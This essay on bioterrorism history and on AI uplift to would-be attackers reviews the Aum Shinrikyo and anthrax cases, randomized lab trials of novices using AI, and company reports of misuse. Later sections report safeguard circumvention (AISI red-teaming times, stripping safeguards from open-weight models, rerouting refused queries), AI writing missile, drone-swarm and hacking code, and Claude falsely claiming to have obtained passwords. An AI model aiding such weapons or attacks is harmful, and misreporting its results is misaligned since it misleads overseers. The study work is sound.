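The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing at least seven people. On 20 March 1995, expecting a police raid, its members released more on the Tokyo subway. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that 13 people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured. A glossary published with Bleek's article gives 12 dead and 1,039 injured. Some recent counts give 14 dead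 because they include a woman who was severely disabled by the gas and died in 2020. The injury counts differ much more, probably because the higher ones include people who went to hospital with mild symptoms or out of fear.

### Why the biological programme failed

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. It is the best source on why the biological programme failed, although Endo refused to talk to the researchers.

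Part of the answer is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that published the study, reproduces his remarks in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

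Better skills in one area would probably not have been enough. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained dangerous bacteria. If it had, its members would probably have struggled to grow them, infected themselves and then failed to spread them effectively.

The cult was also badly run. *ИИ и биотерроризм* (Ovchinsky, 2026) summarises in Russian a November 2026 article by Marshall and Juelich in the online magazine War on the Rocks, which described the cult's problems. Secrecy kept the cult from consulting people who knew more. Leaders made technical decisions they didn't understand, and rivalry encouraged members to use weapons they had not properly tested. Endo had no deep training in the bacteria he was working with, and he gave important jobs to people with no training in biology. When members wanted to buy a commercial sprayer, which would have taken two months to arrive, Asahara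 told them to build one instead, and it broke down repeatedly.

Fear of the police set the cult's weapons programmes back almost as much. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its laboratories. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin by-products near one of its compounds, so the cult destroyed most of its stock and later had to make the batch for the subway attack in a hurry. Danzig thought the policing had been remarkably lax, but it still interrupted the programmes several times.

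None of this greatly reassured Danzig and his colleagues, because the cult kept trying until it succeeded with sarin. They compare the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless "but some chambers are loaded" (quoted in CNAS 2011).

Even if the cult's attacks had fully succeeded, they probably would not have killed a large part of humanity. Botulinum toxin is a poison, and anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so the cult could have killed only the people it exposed. It also reportedly sent doctors and nurses to central Africa to look for Ebola, but nobody has shown that they found any. No terrorists are known to have come close to acquiring a weapon that could start a pandemic.

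### The Oregon poisonings and the anthrax letters

In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune in Oregon, put salmonella in the salad bars of ten restaurants. They hoped to win a county election by making other residents too ill to vote. The poisonings made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Health officials blamed careless restaurant workers, and learned the truth only a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused his own aides.

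The Rajneeshees had trained medical staff and chose a much easier task than Aum did. Their attack is good evidence that a small group can use a biological agent without anyone noticing, but not evidence about mass killing, since they did not attempt it.

If the FBI is right, the anthrax letters came from someone far more skilled. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government, had sent them alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of the US National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence was not enough by itself to establish where the anthrax came from. The letters killed 5 people and made 17 others ill.

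| Case | Apparent aim | Most relevant expertise | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee poisonings, 1984 | Win a local election | Medical staff | 0 |
| Aum's biological attacks, 1990–1993 | Mass killing | A veterinary graduate with some training in virology | 0 |
| Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | Mass killing, and disrupting a police raid | Trained chemists | 12 to 14 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Unclear | A senior weapons researcher, according to the FBI | 5 |

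Ivins had the training, the laboratory and the bacteria, so he faced few of the obstacles that defeated Aum. But some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin, which suggests the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. The five deaths may therefore be a poor guide to what a determined insider could do. Audrey Kurth Cronin, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, expects novel threats from trained insiders, reckless amateurs and state-sponsored groups to be more serious than bioterrorism with familiar agents.

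### Predictions that failed

The subway attack and the letters convinced many people that worse would follow. Several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), but no such attack came.

The terrorism researcher Peter Bergen recounts this history in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, the US military academy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. President George W. Bush's government feared that Iraq might give chemical or biological weapons to al-Qaeda, and invaded in 2003, but Iraq had no such weapons. Some 200,000 Iraqi civilians were killed in the invasion and the civil war that followed, so the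 reaction to the imagined threat killed far more people than any terrorist's chemical or biological weapon has.

The terrorists' interest was real, but their results were poor. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, describes the laboratories, plans for nerve agents and videotaped experiments that US forces found in al-Qaeda's compounds in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but a CIA officer who worked against the bombers told Bergen that the explosions, not the chlorine, killed people. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet it produced only crude chlorine devices and weak mustard gas.

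Simpler methods killed more people. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in a Florida nightclub, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. Subrahmanian (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that terrorists are often conservative about technology because a failure can be fatal to them.

Despite this history, Bergen thinks the future may be different, for several reasons.

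- AI can design new organisms. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by AI. These were not pathogens and might be useful against harmful bacteria.
- General-purpose models know a lot about laboratory work. Some outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical procedures, according to a warning in June 2026 whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
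- Terrorists are often educated. More than half of the 79 people responsible for five major jihadist attacks had been to university, and more than half of those had studied science or technology.
- The people raising the alarm are mostly leaders of the AI industry and not politicians, so Bergen is less inclined to dismiss it as political hype.

The second reason is the best because it concerns the kind of help that Aum lacked. Bergen himself says that making a new virus still takes a specialised laboratory. The education of terrorists supports both sides of the argument, since the educated terrorists of the past also failed. AI executives know their models well, but they are odd sources to rely on because they profit when people believe the models are extraordinarily powerful.

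Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamic extremism in the 1990s, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. He is right that a government can prepare for the wrong attack. But the false alarms of 2002 are weak evidence about AI, because they depended on claims about what Iraq and al-Qaeda possessed, whereas researchers can test what information a model can provide.

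### Killing by governments

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, more than 200,000 times the number killed by Aum's sarin attacks and the anthrax letters combined.

The best-known estimate of killings by all governments comes from the political scientist R. J. Rummel, who counted deliberate killing outside combat and called it "democide". He first put the twentieth-century total at about 174 million, but later raised it to 262 million by adding 50 million deaths under colonial rule and 38 million in the famine caused by China's Great Leap Forward.

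Many historians think these totals are much too high. Rummel combined published estimates of very uneven quality, many of them from before the Soviet archives opened. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder, drawing on later research, estimates that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about six million people, or nine million including foreseeable deaths. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count famines. Estimates of deaths in the Great Leap famine range from about 15 million to 55 million, and historians also disagree about how much of it was intentional. But even a strict count for the century comes to tens of millions.

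Advanced weapons explain little of this. The Soviet Union had an enormous biological weapons programme, but it killed its own people with bullets, hunger and labour camps. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes and clubs. By one estimate, around 200,000 people took part. Unlike Aum, these regimes controlled a very large number of people who would kill or help others to kill. If AI could do the work of those people, it would remove the main practical limit on the kind of mass murder that has happened most often.

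On past evidence, a ruler is much more likely than a cult to commit mass murder. But rulers have wanted to govern the survivors, and none is known to have tried to kill everyone, so we cannot infer from their death tolls how likely anyone is to attempt human extinction. The record could also understate the danger from small groups, because AI might multiply their power by much more than it multiplies a government's.

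### Which obstacles AI could remove

Lack of knowledge is the obstacle that AI is most likely to reduce. Aum had one partly trained virologist doing work that required several kinds of scientist and engineer. Marshall and Juelich argue that AI makes such a group less dependent on recruiting specialists. They also describe a microbiologist who worked for al-Qaeda and complained about shortages of staff, time and suitable bacteria, but was unwilling to do any laboratory work himself. Al-Qaeda could have got instructions from AI, but would still have needed someone to carry them out in the laboratory.

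How much this would help depends on how hard the practical work is. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. If they are right, Aum failed more because of its incompetence than because the task was difficult, though Bleek thinks both contributed.

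AI would help less with bad organisation. Aum tested its supposed botulinum toxin on mice, saw no clear effect and sprayed it anyway. An AI adviser would presumably have pointed out that the toxin did not work, but Asahara already had advisers and tended not to listen to bad news. One person working with AI would have no rivals or hierarchy to contend with. He would also have nobody to stop him acting on a delusion, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might increase that risk.

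Nuclear weapons have stayed in the hands of states because the materials are hard to get, and free expert advice would not change that. AI could make more difference to biological weapons because, according to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, most of their cost is expertise rather than equipment. But AI advice does not provide the pathogen itself. Aum was afraid to order dangerous bacteria from a legitimate supplier because the police might trace the order, and someone with an AI adviser would have just as much reason to be afraid, as long as suppliers check their customers.

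AI could make secrecy easier because fewer people would need to know about the plot. Aum had to hide its plans from thousands of followers, and its leaders murdered people partly to stop them talking. A lone attacker who used a company's model would still leave a written record of his questions, and the company might report him. He could avoid that risk by using an open-weight model, but he would still have to buy supplies and find somewhere to work.

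AI would have removed some of Aum's problems and left others. AI would probably be most useful to a patient, competent person who has access to a laboratory and lacks only specialised knowledge. No one in the known record both fits that description and clearly wanted to kill as many people as possible.

### How much so few cases can show

This history suggests that attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out. Transformer points out that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the country's deadliest biological attack in modern times.

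But a short period without an attack cannot rule out a worrying level of risk. If the chance of a catastrophic biological attack by terrorists had been 8% in every year since 1990, when Aum started spraying, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 36 years without one. The record fits a risk of 2% a year, but it fits a risk of nearly zero just as well. If the risk were 2% a year and stayed there, an attack would be more likely than not within the next 35 years.

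Counting attempts instead of years does not help much. The glossary published with Bleek's article lists six failed biological attacks by Aum, but the cult probably used harmless material in all of them, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to six independent tests of whether bioterrorism is possible.

Some failed attempts may also be missing from the public record. The police did not notice Aum's 1990 attacks, and if the cult had dissolved before it used sarin, historians might never have learned that it had sprayed the capital. Governments also keep some foiled plots secret. Hidden failures would mean that more people have the motive than the known cases suggest, but that each attempt is less likely to succeed.

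Even the famous cases contain doubtful details. In *Death Cult Drones, Maybe*, Scheu and Bleek examined a popular story that Aum had acquired two remote-controlled helicopters to spread chemical weapons. They found poor sourcing and writers who cited one another, and they suspect these problems are common.

The greatest difficulty in applying this record to AI is that no past attacker had cheap expert help at any hour. The closest precedent is the internet, which since 1995 has given billions of people access to scientific papers without causing a wave of biological attacks. That is some reason to doubt that information alone makes much difference. But Aum's scientists had papers to read and still needed someone who could look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong.

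## Controlled trials: how much AI helps novices with dangerous biology

A chatbot might have been able to explain to Aum Shinrikyo why its experiments failed. To find out how much difference such help makes, researchers have given AI to people with little or no laboratory experience and asked them to do harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as making a biological weapon.

### Why the comparison group needs the internet

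A novice who succeeds with AI might also have succeeded with just a search engine, so a trial that measures how much AI helps needs a control group that has the internet but no AI. In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots suggested possible pandemic pathogens to students within an hour, but no group tried the same task without chatbots.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews that exercise and two early studies that did make the comparison. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating biological threats and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy only slightly, a difference that could have been due to chance. RAND compared attack plans written with and without AI and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were.

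Without a comparison group, a trial can make AI seem more helpful to novices than it is. In the largest laboratory trial so far, 69% of the novices with AI grew human cells to the required standard, but so did 55% of those with only the internet, so most of the people who succeeded with AI would probably have succeeded without it.

Researchers also have to decide at random who gets AI. If participants could choose, the most determined might choose AI, and any success that came from their determination would look like uplift from AI.

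### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week.

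Seventy-seven of the participants, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial's five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. Three of the five were the core tasks. Participants received safety training but no other laboratory instruction, and they had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use.

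Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

AI seems to have helped people get started and keep going, even though it did not increase the share who finished. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

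The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main comparison publicly before the work began, so they could not quietly replace it with one that made AI look safer.

### How much the trial could have missed

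Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial provides much weaker evidence than its size suggests. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead. The simple comparison of finishers is consistent with AI users succeeding anywhere from about a quarter as often as people without AI to 2.6 times as often.

Active Site had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial's statistical power (its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real) was only about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and about 75% for a tripling.

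Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 would succeed at a task with the internet, about 14 would succeed with AI, but the number could plausibly be as low as 7 or as high as 26. They put the chance that AI helps at all at about 86%.

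In the same model, the ratio for the whole core sequence was estimated at 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35, so there is no sign here that a small advantage at each task multiplies over several tasks. The combined analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few people finished.

The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. The invented example of 80 would-be killers assumed that AI made the necessary skill a thousand times more common, while even the top of the trial's range is less than a threefold increase. But five people in the trial with no AI and almost no experience finished the core tasks in eight weeks. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in an essay for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that experts had disagreed strongly about what novices could do unaided.

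The result of five out of 76 does not estimate how many people could make a weapon, because the trial's conditions differed from an attacker's. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the work into tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to obtain everything, combine the steps and avoid attention, but could take longer than eight weeks and ask questions on internet forums, which the trial did not allow.

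A smaller experiment had a more worrying result but is much weaker evidence. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of laboratory work to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about one time in four. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which makes it harder to say what either group could have done alone.

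Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching the participants. In an early version of the set-up, people could talk to ChatGPT and show it video, but it often told them to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The text-only model that replaced it did not do this, but its long answers slowed people down. They conclude that such studies should concentrate on how AI helps rather than on statistical significance. That makes sense for a pilot with ten people, but anyone setting safety rules also needs to know how large the effect is.

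### Much larger effects at a computer

AI made far more difference when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve good or harmful ends, and "in silico" means on a computer. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the study. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks, and those with AI could consult several models and compare the answers.

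Zhang and colleagues say that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers per wrong answer. Novices without AI got about 5% right, or 1 right for every 19 wrong. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 4 right for every 19 wrong, or 18%. Novices with AI therefore got about three and a half times as many right, which is still a very large improvement.

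Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On a virology test, the novices with AI scored 28%, the experts 22% and the novices without AI 5%. On a test about human pathogens, the scores were 41%, 31% and 10%. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25% for the novices with AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and nobody tested them with AI.

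The study has weaknesses. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and not using it. Forty-seven people with scientific training and programming experience did the longer tasks. AI made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, where novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the most relevant scientific paper for that benchmark. If this explains the result, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, part of AI's advantage on the other benchmarks came from finding the right source.

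The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar result for written plans. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment as non-experts with only the internet, with a range of 2.8 to 7.9. AISI checked some of the plans in a laboratory, so its scores did not depend only on how convincing the text looked.

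### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5 of 76 finished | 4 of 77 finished |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | One laboratory experiment, first attempt | 1 of 5 succeeded | 3 of 5 succeeded |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions and programming on a computer | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |

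Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies measured different things. A correct answer can be just one step in a laboratory task that fails for other reasons. Zhang's novices could also paste a precise, expert-written question into a chatbot, while the novices in the laboratory often had to work out what to ask.

A lack of hands-on skill, the usual explanation for the gap, cannot fully explain it. Participants in the Active Site trial did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it. But more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which depends heavily on careful handling. Far fewer people succeeded at a task that also required them to analyse genetic sequences, which the models often got wrong.

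*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. In that task, 56 people with AI had appeared to choose the right materials but only 12 had finished, which made poor laboratory technique look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used the right materials and a method that could work. The success rate among people with a sound plan was therefore 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

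This is good evidence that bad planning, and not just clumsiness, held people back. It does not prove that everyone with a sound plan would have had a 41% chance, because the 29 may have been the most careful people in the group. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. They think a new trial might find more uplift.

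Many novices also used the models poorly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment may be the quickest way to get useful advice. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%. The novices were evidently rejecting good answers, choosing bad ones or asking the wrong questions.

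Beginners struggle to do better because they cannot easily tell good advice from bad. Zhang's novices with AI scored about 45% on average on answers they said they were completely certain of. Wrong answers matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a single one can waste a week.

Better models will make fewer mistakes and may prompt confused users for missing information. Practice with chatbots will make people better at using them. Neither will give anyone hands-on skill, although Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require much of it. The more the failures in 2025 came from bad advice, the less we can infer from them about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

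### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. Trained biologists know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so AI should become useful to them before it becomes useful to beginners. Regulators who wait for a trial in which novices succeed may therefore act long after AI has begun to help more capable attackers. Past attackers also had training. Aum's Seiichi Endo had studied virology, and Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, was a senior biodefence researcher.

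But novices vastly outnumber skilled people. Suppose again that 80 people in the world want to kill as many people as possible, and that 30,000 people already have the skill to assemble a virus. If skilled people are as likely as anyone else to want mass death, the expected number of skilled people among the 80 is about 0.0003. AI that raised a skilled killer's chance of success by 50 percentage points would then add about as much danger as AI that raised each of the 80 people's chances by two in a million.

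But this compares complete beginners with the world's top specialists and leaves out everyone in between. Suppose 1 person in 100 has studied some biology at university. On average, 0.8 of the 80 would have done so. If AI raised these people's chance of success from 1% to 20%, it would add as much danger as raising the chance for all 80 by about 0.2 percentage points. A trial with 153 novices could not detect a rise that small. A trial can therefore find no significant uplift among novices even if AI has increased the danger from them, and it may miss a larger increase among people with a little training.

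Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, while specialists mainly gain speed and help with problems outside their field. They add that a modest gain for a government laboratory could matter more than a large one for a lone attacker, because the government already has staff and equipment.

Some evidence suggests that trained people gain more from AI, but it comes from written tasks. In OpenAI's early study, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of people with biology doctorates by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students by 0.25, but neither change was statistically significant. Anthropic's later tests with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had a clearer result. Biologists with doctorates who wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best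 plans were not fully workable. The Active Site trial found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but nearly all participants were beginners.

No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists. Righetti explains that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define in original research than in a standard task, and that dangerous research needs closer supervision. Experts also differ greatly, so two small groups might be unequal from the start. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without. They could vary which comes first and compare each expert's two results.

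### Newer models

All the published laboratory trials with novices seem to have used models from 2025 or earlier. The more recent evidence comes mostly from testing models without human participants.

By late 2025, AISI found that every leading model it tested was better than experts with doctorates at answering questions about experiments that had gone wrong. The best model scored almost 90% higher than the experts' score of 44%. In mid-2025, models first overtook experts at diagnosing problems from pictures.

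AISI also says that in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding seems to contradict the Active Site trial, where heavier use made no difference. AISI gives no success rate for a group without AI, and determined people may both use AI more and work harder, so it is hard to tell how much the AI helped.

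Benchmarks are moving closer to ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in scientific papers may hide the ambiguity that scientists face every day. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that goes further by measuring how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out on its own. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which current models could accurately guide a user through making a live virus. But a beginner may be unable to follow even accurate guidance.

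Machines might eventually do the part that beginners find hardest. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials and repaired some faults, and that the experiments used only DNA and RNA, not living cells. The work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous. But if companies rent out such laboratories, customers would need less skill, and checks on them and their orders would matter more.

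AI might also make it harder to keep specialised biological software from people who would misuse it. Developers sometimes publish a paper about a tool but withhold the tool itself, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can re-create such tools from limited public information. The better agents can do this, the less protection withholding a tool gives. Re-created tools would mostly help people who already know what to do with them, which is another reason to include trained biologists in trials.

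### Safeguards, and how often to run trials

The Active Site trial measured what novices could do with models without safeguards. Ordinary users face more obstacles, though these may not be very large. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards. However, someone asking a test question has not told the model that he wants to hurt anyone, so the figure may overstate how easily an attacker could get help.

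AISI tests safeguards by trying to get round them. For every system it has tested, it has found a method that works across many kinds of harmful request. But this is getting harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. A novice would probably need much longer, but could instead use an open-weight model and cheaply remove its safeguards. AISI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, they would have caught up with the models used in the Active Site trial by about the spring of 2026.

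Righetti wants large trials at least twice a year to check whether benchmarks are still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He considers the money less of a barrier than finding people who can run a trial well. Four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. He accepts that companies will release models before the trials finish, since they can strengthen the safeguards on a closed model if a trial later reveals a problem. That would not work for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall it.

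## Field reports: who has been caught misusing AI, and for what

The volunteers in laboratory trials had no wish to hurt anyone. Researchers get their evidence about people who may want to from the companies that banned them, the police who arrested them and the interviewers who found them afterwards. These records cannot be used to measure uplift because they have no comparison group.

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical of AI misuse.

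### Scientists whose aims nobody knows

The biology cases drew the most alarm. McPhillips reported five of them for CNN in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. But the users were working scientists, Anthropic does not claim they intended harm, and it blocked only some of their work.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters stopped a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that might make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts,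 but the operator returned within days and sent the questions that Claude would refuse to other companies' models. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research papers.

A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks the help was mostly clerical. In a third case, Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins that might become medicines or poisons. Claude helped with most of this work too, since the filters are meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

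Anthropic reports no release of a pathogen or toxin in these five cases. All involved trained people, whom the laboratory trials mostly left out, and several had state support. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most ordinary civilian science.

It may be impossible to say which projects were harmful. The same experiment can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic says most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. The company withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Withholding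 the names is fair to the scientists, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the suspicion was reasonable.

### Missiles, drones and propaganda

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. They hoped to build a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards stopped many of their requests but not all.

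The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But rocket engineers expect failed tests and learn from them, so the failure does not show that Claude's help was useless. The group had also built simulation software that works without Claude, which it could keep using after the ban.

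Anthropic found Russian freelancers using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. A researcher in China built software to plan attacks on air defences and, partway through the project, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic does not report that anyone used either system in combat.

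"Misuse" here means breaking Anthropic's rules, which forbid weapons design and any use from certain countries. American companies legally write similar software for the US military. The cases are therefore good evidence that people in rival countries want AI for military work, but not that those people are less responsible than their American counterparts.

Propagandists found it easy to produce articles with AI but hard to get people to read them. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of what Anthropic identified drew little response. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached more people because it had a real radio station. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that might have led the security forces to act against them, but it did write scripts and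 help score the staff's articles for political loyalty. AI may therefore strengthen governments that already control broadcasters more than outsiders who have to find an audience.

### What AI adds to hacking

Hackers have done far more proven damage with AI than the scientists or the missile builders. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a campaign by a group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state. The table compares that campaign with four later cases from the September report.

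| Who | What AI did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Chinese state hackers, 2025 | Carried out an estimated 80–90% of the campaign | They broke into a few of about 30 targets |
| Suspected Russian state hackers | Ran much of the phishing and rebuilt malicious software when security products detected it | They stole drone makers' e-mails and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
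| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Did nearly all the work in a theft from a software company and about 200 of its customers | They stole personal data and demanded ransoms |
| One French-speaking activist | Helped to find flaws and build a tool for searching stolen data | He or she got inside at least 14 organisations and exposed supporters of a political movement |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Looked for unknown software flaws around the clock | They stole records of students and of citizens in South-East Asia |

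None of the attacks in the September report relied on an entirely new technique. AI mostly supplied labour and speed, so one person could attack dozens of organisations, and some break-ins took only two or three hours. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. The AI also made mistakes, as in the 2025 campaign, when Claude's output sometimes included false claims to have obtained working passwords.

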